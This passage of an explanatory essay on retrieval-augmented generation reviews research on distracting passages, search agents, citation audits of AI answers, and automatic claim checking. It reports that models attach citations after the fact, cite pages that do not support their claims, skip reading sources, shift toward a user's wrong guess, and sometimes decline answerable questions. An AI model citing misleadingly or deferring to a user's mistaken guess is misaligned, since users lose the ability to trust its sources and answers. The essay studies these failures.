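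*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, separates errors caused by missing evidence from errors in using it. A set of passages is sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so passages containing a clear falsehood can count as sufficient.

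Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply this definition after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The leading models of 2024 gave some wrong answers even with sufficient passages, and they were still right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient ones. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others came from the model's training. Sometimes the model combined its training with the passages. In one case, the passages listed a film's actresses, and the model needed information from training about which of them had played a certain television role. A verifier that rejected every answer based on insufficient passages would also reject these correct answers.

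Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Retrieval is partly meant to reduce refusals, but when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests more recent models, reports both this failure and the opposite one, in which models decline even though the passages contain the answer.

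Joren and colleagues then added a gate that combines the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence and withholds answers that score too low. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. The gate accepts or rejects answers, as a verifier should, but it scores each answer as a whole, without checking its separate claims.

A model's memory can also contradict the text it retrieves. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this as one of three types of knowledge conflict. In the other two, retrieved passages contradict each other, or the model's memory is inconsistent, so it gives different answers when a question is reworded. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with their memory.

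Estimates of how often a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which a model kept to its memory 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which models followed the passage 96% of the time. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent text written to support the false answer, and the paper attributes the gap to this difference in quality. If that is right, a generator is most likely to accept a false page when the page is well written, which is a problem for a pool that contains professionally optimised pages.

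### How one passage changes the use of another

When a filter wrongly accepts a document, the user gets one bad document. In RAG, a bad passage can also stop the model from using a good one, because the model reads them together.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this in two steps. They first gave a model a question with a single irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer:

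distracting effect = 1 − p(decline | question, passage)

A passage counted as a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. The experiment put a distractor next to a passage that did contain the answer. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy was 79% to 84% with the answer passage alone and 67% to 75% with a hard distractor beside it, while weak distractors lowered accuracy less.

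In one test, a three-billion-parameter model had to name the film that features the song "On the Road Again". The good passage linked the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Reranking moved relevant passages up but made this problem worse in one respect, because the irrelevant passages that remained near the top were more distracting on average than those near the top without reranking. The reranker and the generator are apparently misled by the same kinds of passage. This is bad for a two-stage pipeline because the later stage is weakest on the mistakes that the earlier stage lets through.

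A few hard distractors may do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with one good passage and many others, and varied how many of the others were hard distractors. Their hard distractors were passages that BM25 had retrieved for the question but that did not contain the answer, so they closely resembled the mistakes of a real screen. The explanation that Gao and colleagues give uses attention, the set of weights that determines how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. For long inputs, their formula reduces to:

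attention on the good passage ≈ A / (1 + p × (r − 1))

A is the attention the good passage gets when all the others are unrelated to the question. p is the share of the others that are hard distractors, and r is how many times more attention a hard distractor gets than an unrelated passage. If r is 30, an invented value, making 10% of the other passages hard distractors cuts attention on the good one by 74%, and making all of them hard distractors cuts it by 97%. The first 10% therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the loss.

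Accuracy fell in a similar pattern, though less steeply. In one test, the first tenth of the distractors caused 58% of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's total accuracy loss, so removing only some of them recovers little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the input, unless it removed nearly all the hard distractors.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested stronger reasoning models with misleading passages that another model had written for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one set of questions but only from 66% to 64% on another. On the first set, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77% to 72%, so a more capable model is evidently not always more robust. Passages written to mislead are a severe test, and the size of their effect depends heavily on both the model and the questions.

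### Why nobody can look up what the generator rejected

After a semantic filter runs, its operator can list the documents it accepted and rejected and compare those decisions with the expensive model's verdicts. A generator produces only text, with no record of which retrieved passages it relied on or ignored. The model can add citations after composing the answer, so they may not show which passages it used.

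An engineer could remove one passage, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. But because passages affect each other, the result applies only to that set of passages, and ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets. Amiraz and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each passage alone, but the generator reads the passages together.

The generator's verdict on a passage also has no fixed label to be compared with, because whether it should "accept" the passage depends on the sentence it is about to write. Passage A in the migraine example is good evidence about adults but no evidence about teenagers. In contract review, by contrast, whether a contract contains a certain promise does not depend on what anyone writes about it later.

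People can still estimate how often claims are unsupported by grading the claims in a sample of, say, 500 finished answers. The estimate applies only to one mix of questions, one model and one index. It also depends on how strictly the graders treat small changes in meaning, such as a dropped "most", and it leaves out omissions unless the graders also read the sources.

### Pages that the model finds but does not open

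In the bowel programme, a clinician examines every patient who attends a colonoscopy, but a search assistant may not open the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied this with 225 facts that had changed after the training cutoff reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model's memory would tend to give an outdated answer. The facts include athletes' clubs, company revenues, warnings on drug labels and deaths. Each has a known old and new value, which makes an outdated answer easy to recognise.

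They first tested Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. It searched every time, but in 53.6% of episodes it opened no page and answered from snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows with each link. One episode asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It confirmed that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

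To compare models on equal terms, Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models the same ten search results for each fact, always including a page with the correct answer. The share of episodes in which a model opened none of the results ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share was only 9.9%, so this behavior seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model.

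Across all seven configurations, answers were stale in 6.4% of snippet-only episodes, 1.7% of episodes where the model opened a page but cited none it had opened, and 1.3% of episodes where it cited an opened page. For sports, the openly available models gave stale answers in 20.2% of snippet-only episodes and in one of 48 episodes where they cited an opened page. These gaps don't measure the effect of reading, because weaker models may also read less. Qwen3 8B, for example, had the highest share of snippet-only episodes and the lowest accuracy on plain questions.

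Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 claims that an athlete played for a club they had already left, and varied the evidence. The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty or gave no verdict.

| Evidence available | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
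| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, which the model could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma never opened a page in the search condition, but made no mistakes when the page was in its prompt. Qwen did best with no evidence, but this probably does not reflect knowledge, because every claim was false and a model that rejects most claims by default would score well. The search results may also have misled Qwen, because they contained the old club for 70% of the sports facts and the new club for 72%.

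To find out why some errors survive when the page is in the prompt, Walters and colleagues applied a technique called the logit lens to the same three models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens estimates which words the model favours at each one. The prompts gave an athlete's old club in a short list of facts, and in half of them the athlete's current Wikipedia page followed the list.

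When Qwen and gpt-oss-20b answered correctly, the new club's internal score passed the old club's in the upper layers and stayed higher. When they failed, the new club scored higher for a while, but the old club passed it in the final layers. In Gemma's failures, the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. The page always had some effect. In Qwen's failures, it raised the new club's score by an average of 3.4 and lowered the old club's by 2.4, compared with 9.5 and 7.4 in its successes.

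So the page changes how strongly the model favors one answer over another, whereas a verifier would accept or reject the page. Walters and colleagues did not alter the layers to test their explanation, so their analysis does not establish what causes the reversal. Their prompts also named the old club, so the page conflicted with other text in the prompt as well as with the model's memory.

The same study also strongly supports using search. Without search, the seven configurations judged 46% to 58% of claims correctly, excluding those they declined to judge, which is about as good as guessing. With the fixed search results, they judged 77% to 94% correctly, gains of 27 to 42 percentage points. Luna's reliance on snippets did not obviously hurt its accuracy on plain questions. It answered 93.5% correctly with its own search and 91.8% with the fixed results, where it opened pages far more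 often.

Snippets in the search results showed the current value for 90% of the finance facts but only 8% of the drug label changes. An assistant that answers without opening the page therefore takes a much larger risk with a medical question than with one about quarterly revenue.

### How errors add up over an answer

Most written answers contain several claims. If an answer has n claims, and each is unsupported with probability e, independently of the others, then:

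share of answers with at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If 3% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 31% of answers with 12 claims will contain at least one error (1 − 0.97^12). With 30 claims, the share is about 60%. To keep it at 5% for answers with 12 claims, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.4%.

A filter's output contains errors too, but a lawyer who finds an irrelevant contract in the list can set it aside and use the rest. The claims in a written answer often depend on each other, so one wrong figure can invalidate the conclusion.

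In practice, errors probably cluster, since one missing or misread passage can affect several claims. Suppose that 1% of claims are unsupported in nine answers out of ten, and 21% are in the tenth. The average is still 3%, but only about 20% of answers contain an unsupported claim, instead of 31%. Those answers average 1.8 unsupported claims instead of 1.2.

Clustering also makes a failed check more informative. If errors are independent, a reader who finds one unsupported claim learns nothing about the others. In the clustered example, finding one raises the chance that the next claim is also unsupported from 3% to 15%. A successful check is less informative, because it lowers the chance that the answer is one of the bad ones only from 10% to about 8%.

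Walters and colleagues found a strong association between stale answers and citations that contradict them. When a question asked for sources, the cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 cases where the answer was stale, and in six of 694 where it was current. They call these citations unfaithful, meaning that the page contradicts the answer, not that it had no influence on it. But much of this association is built in, because a stale answer will contradict any up-to-date page the model cites. The result shows that one mistake can count as two errors, but it doesn't show how errors cluster across a long answer.

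### When the writer also controls the search

In the simplest RAG systems, the generator receives whatever the retriever returns. An agent, by contrast, writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop, so the model that writes the answer also controls the screening step. The equivalent in the bowel programme would be letting the clinician who performs the colonoscopies choose who receives a kit.

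In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) show how much this control matters. They gave six agents the same retriever, the same pool of about 100,000 documents and the same 830 difficult questions. The agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the documents sufficient to derive the answer. Because the retriever was identical, the difference must come from the queries. Recall therefore depends here on the model writing the answer, whereas in the two-stage arithmetic it is a property of the screen.

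For 366 of the questions, some agents found at least one of these documents and others found none. Agents that found one or more answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that found none. Running more searches did not make up for poor ones, since the least accurate agent ran a median of 33 per question and the most accurate ran 14.

An agent's early guess can determine what it looks for. One question described a place through several clues, including a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird of Idaho. The agent GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the place was outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, checked American states one by one and found Idaho. On the full set of questions, though,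 GLM 5.1 was more accurate than Kimi K2.6.

The wrong guess can also come from the user. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events. They asked agents each question with and without a remark in which the user proposed a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check it. The remark lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and reduced the share of runs in which its searches returned any document supporting the right answer by 55.5 points. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as badly.

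Three other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 15 to 22 points even though their searches returned the contrary evidence about as often as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The search engine matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name favoured documents containing it. The effect on retrieval may be smaller with other search engines.

Reading more contrary evidence did not reliably make the agents more accurate. When Xiao and Yu instructed them to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened hardly any more documents that contradicted the hypothesis. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of these documents, and its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

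Agents also often stop searching too early or too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. The agents that Liu and Zhu tested often searched for too long. Between 77% and 94% of their searches added no new evidence, and their unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as their successful ones. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), stating a limit on the number of steps led small models to stop near the limit, whatever they had found.

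In the formal model from *DRNOISE* (2026), each decision to search or stop depends on everything the agent has retrieved so far, so a misleading page near the start can change every later search. This dependence also undermines calibration, because a threshold or error rate that engineers measure on one set of questions may not hold when users phrase theirs differently or add their own guess.

### How well strong generators reject bad passages

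One could argue that a strong generator does verify, because it reads every passage it receives and filters out the bad ones, even if it keeps no record of doing so.

Some results support this. Gemma stopped making mistakes about athletes' clubs once it had the right page in its prompt. Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the relevant documents without making it search for them. It answered 87.4% of questions correctly with only the documents sufficient for the answer, and 87.5% when they added the other relevant ones. The extra documents did not lower its accuracy, but they were on topic and nobody had written them to mislead.

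Xiao and Yu also compared active search with a condition in which the model received all the evidence. During search, nine of the ten models adopted a wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first in the results. When they received all the evidence, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect of order. This suggests current models can weigh conflicting passages consistently when they have the complete set. But the set had only five documents of about 18 words each. In the published example, three of the five supported the right answer, so a model could have answered correctly just by counting the documents that supported each answer.

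The reply is much weaker when a passage looks good but is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in passages with a plausible wrong one. According to Mohammadi's summary of the results, telling small models to decline when the evidence was inadequate worked well if the evidence was missing, but not if it was misleading. A larger model might have learned the right answer in training and detect the conflict, but it could not do this for a fact that changed after its training.

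A colonoscopy can correct the stool test because it provides new information about the patient. A generator can check whether a retrieved passage is true only against its memory and the other passages that the same screen let through. An agent can search for independent confirmation, but this step isn't automatic, and its searches may favour the conclusion it has already reached.

A generator that rejected every bad passage would still make some of the errors described in this section. In the migraine example, all three passages were accurate.

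## What a citation does and does not show

A generator keeps no record of which passages it relied on. What users see instead is a citation, usually a small link after a sentence. It is easy to take the link as a sign that something has checked the sentence, but a citation raises four separate questions:

1. Support: does the cited page state or imply the claim?
2. Citation faithfulness: did the page influence the claim, or did the model attach it afterwards?
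3. Suitability: is the page a good source for this kind of claim?
4. Truth: is the claim correct?

Suppose a man in England asks an assistant how much blood in a stool sample leads to further tests. The assistant answers "120 micrograms per gram" and links to an NHS page from 2025. The page supports the claim, and the NHS is a suitable source, but the claim is false for this man because his local clinics have already switched to the new bowel screening threshold of 80. Readers can't tell from the answer whether the page influenced it, since the model could have learned the old figure in training. If the assistant had answered "80" and linked to an anonymous blog post with that figure, the claim would have been true and supported, but the source would have been unsuitable.

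Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each made a false statement, or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, in 17% to 33% of its answers. In a trial run, the LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

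### Citation precision and citation recall

Support is the easiest of the four properties to measure, because a person can open the page and compare it with the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of it:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences that make a claim about the world

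citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Nearly every sentence needs a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. If two citations each support half of a sentence and together support all of it, both count as correct. For example, a sentence about the benefits of cycling might cite one page on heart health and another on cholesterol.

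Suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has two citations, each supporting half of it. The second has one citation that supports it and one to an irrelevant page. The third has one citation, which contradicts it, and the fourth has none. Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as correct, so citation precision is 60%.

A system could game either measure alone. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give it high citation recall but very low precision, while citing a source for only its safest sentence would give it perfect precision but low recall.

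Citation recall differs from a screen's recall because it covers only the sentences the model wrote. The migraine answer left out the one-year follow-up, but this omission would not lower its citation recall.

Early in 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people judge the answers. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Answers the judges found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, probably because some products copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. This made the citations accurate, but the copied sentences often did not address the question.

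### Three audits from 2026

Google's AI Overviews are written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into single facts and compare each one with the text of all the pages its Overview cited.

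Of the resulting 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the fact. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. One Overview said the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its sources mentioned.

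These results also give some evidence that errors cluster. The Overviews averaged about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims were unsupported independently of each other, only about 22% of Overviews would have no unsupported claims (0.89^13). The actual share was 41.9%, though some of the difference arises because Overviews vary in length and because the researchers had trouble checking certain kinds of pages.

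The figures for medical questions are much worse. Over three days in September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Google produced an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. These Overviews contained 24,060 statements, of which 20.8% were factual claims with no citation and about half had citations that the researchers could check.

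An open-source classifier called HallOumi classified 47.1% of these checkable statements as supported by the cited pages. HallOumi was stricter than people who judged a sample of the same statements, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear on any of the cited pages.

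The 56.7% covers only cited claims, whereas citation recall also counts uncited ones. Including those lowers the supported share to about 40%. The researchers also excluded 10.9% of all statements because they could not read every cited page. Depending on how many of those statements had support, citation recall would be between about 35% and 48%.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) covered more systems in *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. Their data set, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations that they could evaluate, each recorded with the question, a short piece of the answer and the text of the cited page. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, rated the citations.

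Seo and colleagues used a five-level scale for support, which they call fidelity. They counted a citation as a failure if the page supported none of the claims or offered only tangential evidence. Overall, 30.6% of citations failed, with rates ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across the models. They describe the failed citations as distorting their sources, but the failure rate excludes two milder kinds of distortion. In one, the answer drops a critical qualifier. In the other, it reverses a claim or states a hedged one as certain.

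They scored suitability by type of publisher and subject. A discussion forum, for example, gets the top score for programming and the bottom score for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources. The score doesn't account for the quality of the page, so a careful blog post by a cardiologist would fail.

No model did well on both measures. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations failed on support. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate on support, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Part of the difference in support may come from how the researchers extracted the text. Anthropic and Google mark the passage each citation covers. For the other three providers, the researchers took two sentences around each link, which can include a claim the link was never meant to support.

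### Why the figures differ

The three audits measured support in different ways.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Health conversations | Stack Exchange questions |
| Unit | A single fact | A statement with a citation | A citation and the text around it |
| Compared with | Every page the Overview cites | The pages cited for the statement | One cited page |
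| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi | GPT-4o mini |
| Collected in 2026 | March–April | September | March–April |
| Lacking support | 11.0% | 43.3% (52.9% before correction) | 30.6% |

The same answer can get a different result depending on the unit being checked. If a sentence has three citations and only one supports it, the sentence is supported, but two of its three citations fail. Longer units are also harder to support in full. If 89% of single facts are supported, each independently of the others, a statement with three facts will be fully supported only about 70% of the time.

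Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the Overview cited, so a claim linked to the wrong page still counted as supported if another cited page contained the fact. A user who clicked the link would not have found the fact there.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions got worse results partly because they were more complex. But complexity had only a modest effect in their data, with HallOumi finding support for 52.2% of checkable statements on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. The health topic does not explain the gap either. In the audit of trending searches, health claims had the best support of any category, at 94.8%, although only 74 Overviews were about health.

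The questions probably have some effect. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of Overviews in which the same classifier found 67% of statements supported, about 20 points more than in their own evaluation. That result is still 22 points below the 89% for trending searches, but differences in the unit, the eligible pages and the judge could account for much of that gap.

The judges differed in strictness. In samples of 100 verdicts, people agreed with Grok 98 times and with HallOumi 81 times. Grok's two mistakes were both too lenient, while 16 of HallOumi's 19 were too strict.

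All three teams also failed to retrieve some of the cited pages, and each dealt with this differently:

- Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites. A claim that only such a page supported therefore counted as unsupported. If every claim that might have had this kind of support did have it, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.
- Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside if a cited page was unreadable and the readable ones did not support it. They kept it if a readable page did support it. The unreadable pages may have supported some of the statements set aside, so leaving those statements out could have made the support rate either too high or too low.
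- Seo and colleagues dropped every citation whose page they could not retrieve, 36.8% of the total. The losses were concentrated among forums, blogs and social media, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than 27.1%.

Pages can also change after a model cites them. In the climate category of the trending searches, only 48.2% of claims had support, mainly because many searches asked for weather forecasts. The researchers collected the forecast pages hours or days later, when the temperatures on them had changed. Many of those claims may have been correct when Google displayed them.

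The age of the models explains little of the difference between the two Overviews audits, since the audit with the worse result came five months later. The 51.5% support found in 2023 is not directly comparable with the later 89.0%, because in 2023 people judged whole sentences against the citations attached to them, which is a harder test than checking single facts against every cited page. Search products have probably improved, but comparing these figures doesn't show by how much. The CiteTrace figures describe models from the spring of 2026, and providers replace their models every few months.

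### Are the cited pages suitable?

The results of the two audits of Overviews seem to conflict on source quality. Xu and colleagues gave each website a credibility score between 0 and 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. Sources cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of ordinary results.

Agnoli and colleagues found the opposite for health questions. They rated individual pages on six criteria, including whether the page has an identifiable author with credentials, discloses conflicts of interest and gives its dates. The top five ordinary results scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources on four criteria, with no clear difference on the other two. Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government services such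 as the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In the audit of trending searches, half of the links on the first page led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of the links in Overviews. Those links lower the average for the whole page, but the highest-ranked results are better. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews with only the top result, the ordinary result scored higher, at 0.777 to 0.740. With the top five, the scores were almost equal, at 0.740 and 0.734, and with the top ten, the Overviews scored higher.

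So neither audit is evidence that an Overview offers better sources than the first few links. The remaining differences between the audits may come from what each team rated. A score for a whole website doesn't separate its good pages from its bad ones, and the scores covered only 60% of the Overviews' citations. A page can also be wrong even if it meets every criterion for transparency.

Some cited pages may have been written by a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Those sources are not necessarily inaccurate, and the estimate depends on the detector's accuracy. But if one model writes an unsupported claim on a web page and another model cites that page, the citation passes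 a check that the page supports the claim without adding any independent evidence. The articles about an invented concept, which eight of ten search tools cited within a week, are an extreme example.

### Support and truth

Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews with better-supported statements were not more accurate. They had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against the physicians' criteria, then compared each accuracy score with the share of the Overview's statements that had support. The correlation was 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match. Overviews without sources earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39.2%.

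This result may understate the relationship. An average Overview had only three or four statements that HallOumi could score, and HallOumi's scores differed from people's judgments on about one statement in five. With so much noise, a modest link would be hard to detect, though a strong one would probably have been visible. On short, single questions, the correlation was positive but very weak, at 0.06.

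CiteTrace contains a clear example of the same separation between the quality of citations and the correctness of an answer. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so their answers were equally right or equally wrong. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and all their citations supported the claims they were attached to. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations did not support the claims.

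Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. The cited pages may be out of date, or the model may rely mostly on what it learned in training. The model may also write the answer first and then find pages that agree with it.

### Citations attached after the fact

A citation alone does not show that the model got its answer from the cited source. Readers tend to assume that it does, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes as a critical assumption that remains unverified. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document stating that it is Berlin. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from memory and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and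 colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both influenced the answer and supports the claim.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built for RAG. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited them. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about the question, so a model that cites the altered document for it is apparently matching words.

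When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but the model had not previously cited it.

The experiment shows that Command R+ often places citations by matching words, but not that 57% of citations in deployed systems are unfaithful. Few real documents end with a phrase copied from the model's answer, and the test covered only one model, which is now old. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so the altered document may have been cited alongside the right one, not in place of it. Most importantly, the experiment does not establish where the answer came from. The model may have taken it from the right passage both times and then misplaced the citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis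 is limited and that confirming their interpretation would require examining the model's internal states.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

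This happened for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, though the model, the planted phrases and the counting rules all differed. Three search agents built by further training the same Qwen model to give correct answers did no better than the original.

When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in documents that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited 79% to 90% of those documents somewhere in the new answer. That count alone doesn't show that post-rationalization is widespread. When they ran the experiment without planting any words, the figure was 100%, because they had selected only documents that the model already cited.

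In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) come closer to measuring influence. They changed a fact, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the false year, the model used the passages. If it contains the original year, that year must have come from the model's memory, because it is no longer in the passages.

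Five Qwen models and one Llama model, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their classifiable claims from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

These rates also depend on the test. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model seems more likely to answer from memory when the passage is implausible. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both years and wrote that the source seemed wrong. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, and both may contribute to the answer.

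For a user who opens the page, a citation that the model added after writing the claim can be as useful as a faithful one, provided that the page supports the claim. The danger is that the model may have selected the page because it matched the claim. Suppose that a model has learned something false, and that each of five retrieved pages independently has a 10% chance of repeating the error. The chance that at least one page repeats it is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). A model that selects pages for agreement can then cite one that fully supports the error, even if the other four contradict it, and the user sees only the claim and the matching source.

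### What a citation is in a pipeline

In the bowel programme, a colonoscopy produces a result for a named patient. A citation is more like the appointment letter, which gives the place where an examination could happen. The citation is useful because a user who doubts a claim can open one page instead of searching the whole pool again, but it does not show that anyone has checked the claim against that page.

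In the medical audit, Overviews had no sources for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Even when an answer has citations, some may not be checkable. In CiteTrace, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that were no longer accessible.

Checking a citation may not tell the user whether the claim is true. A parent who opened the pages cited for the advice to keep a child awake would find that they do not contain it, but would still not know whether the advice was right. If a page does support a claim, the user must still decide whether the page is reliable and up to date.

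A citation makes the pipeline's verification step possible. A record of that step would also have to state who or what compared the claim with the cited page, and what the result was. An ordinary link contains only an address, so a person or another program still has to open the page and make the comparison.

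## Automatic checking of the written answer

A checker is a program that makes this comparison. A full check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find evidence, either on the cited pages or with a new search.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Delete, revise or flag the claims that fail.

Suppose an answer reads: "NHS England is lowering the threshold for its bowel test. It expects this to find 6,000 more cancers early each year." A checker can't judge the second sentence alone, because "it" and "this" refer back to the first, so the system first rewrites it as "NHS England expects the lower bowel screening threshold to find 6,000 more cancers early each year." The agency's figure is about 600, so the claim fails. The system can then drop the sentence, correct the number or add a warning.

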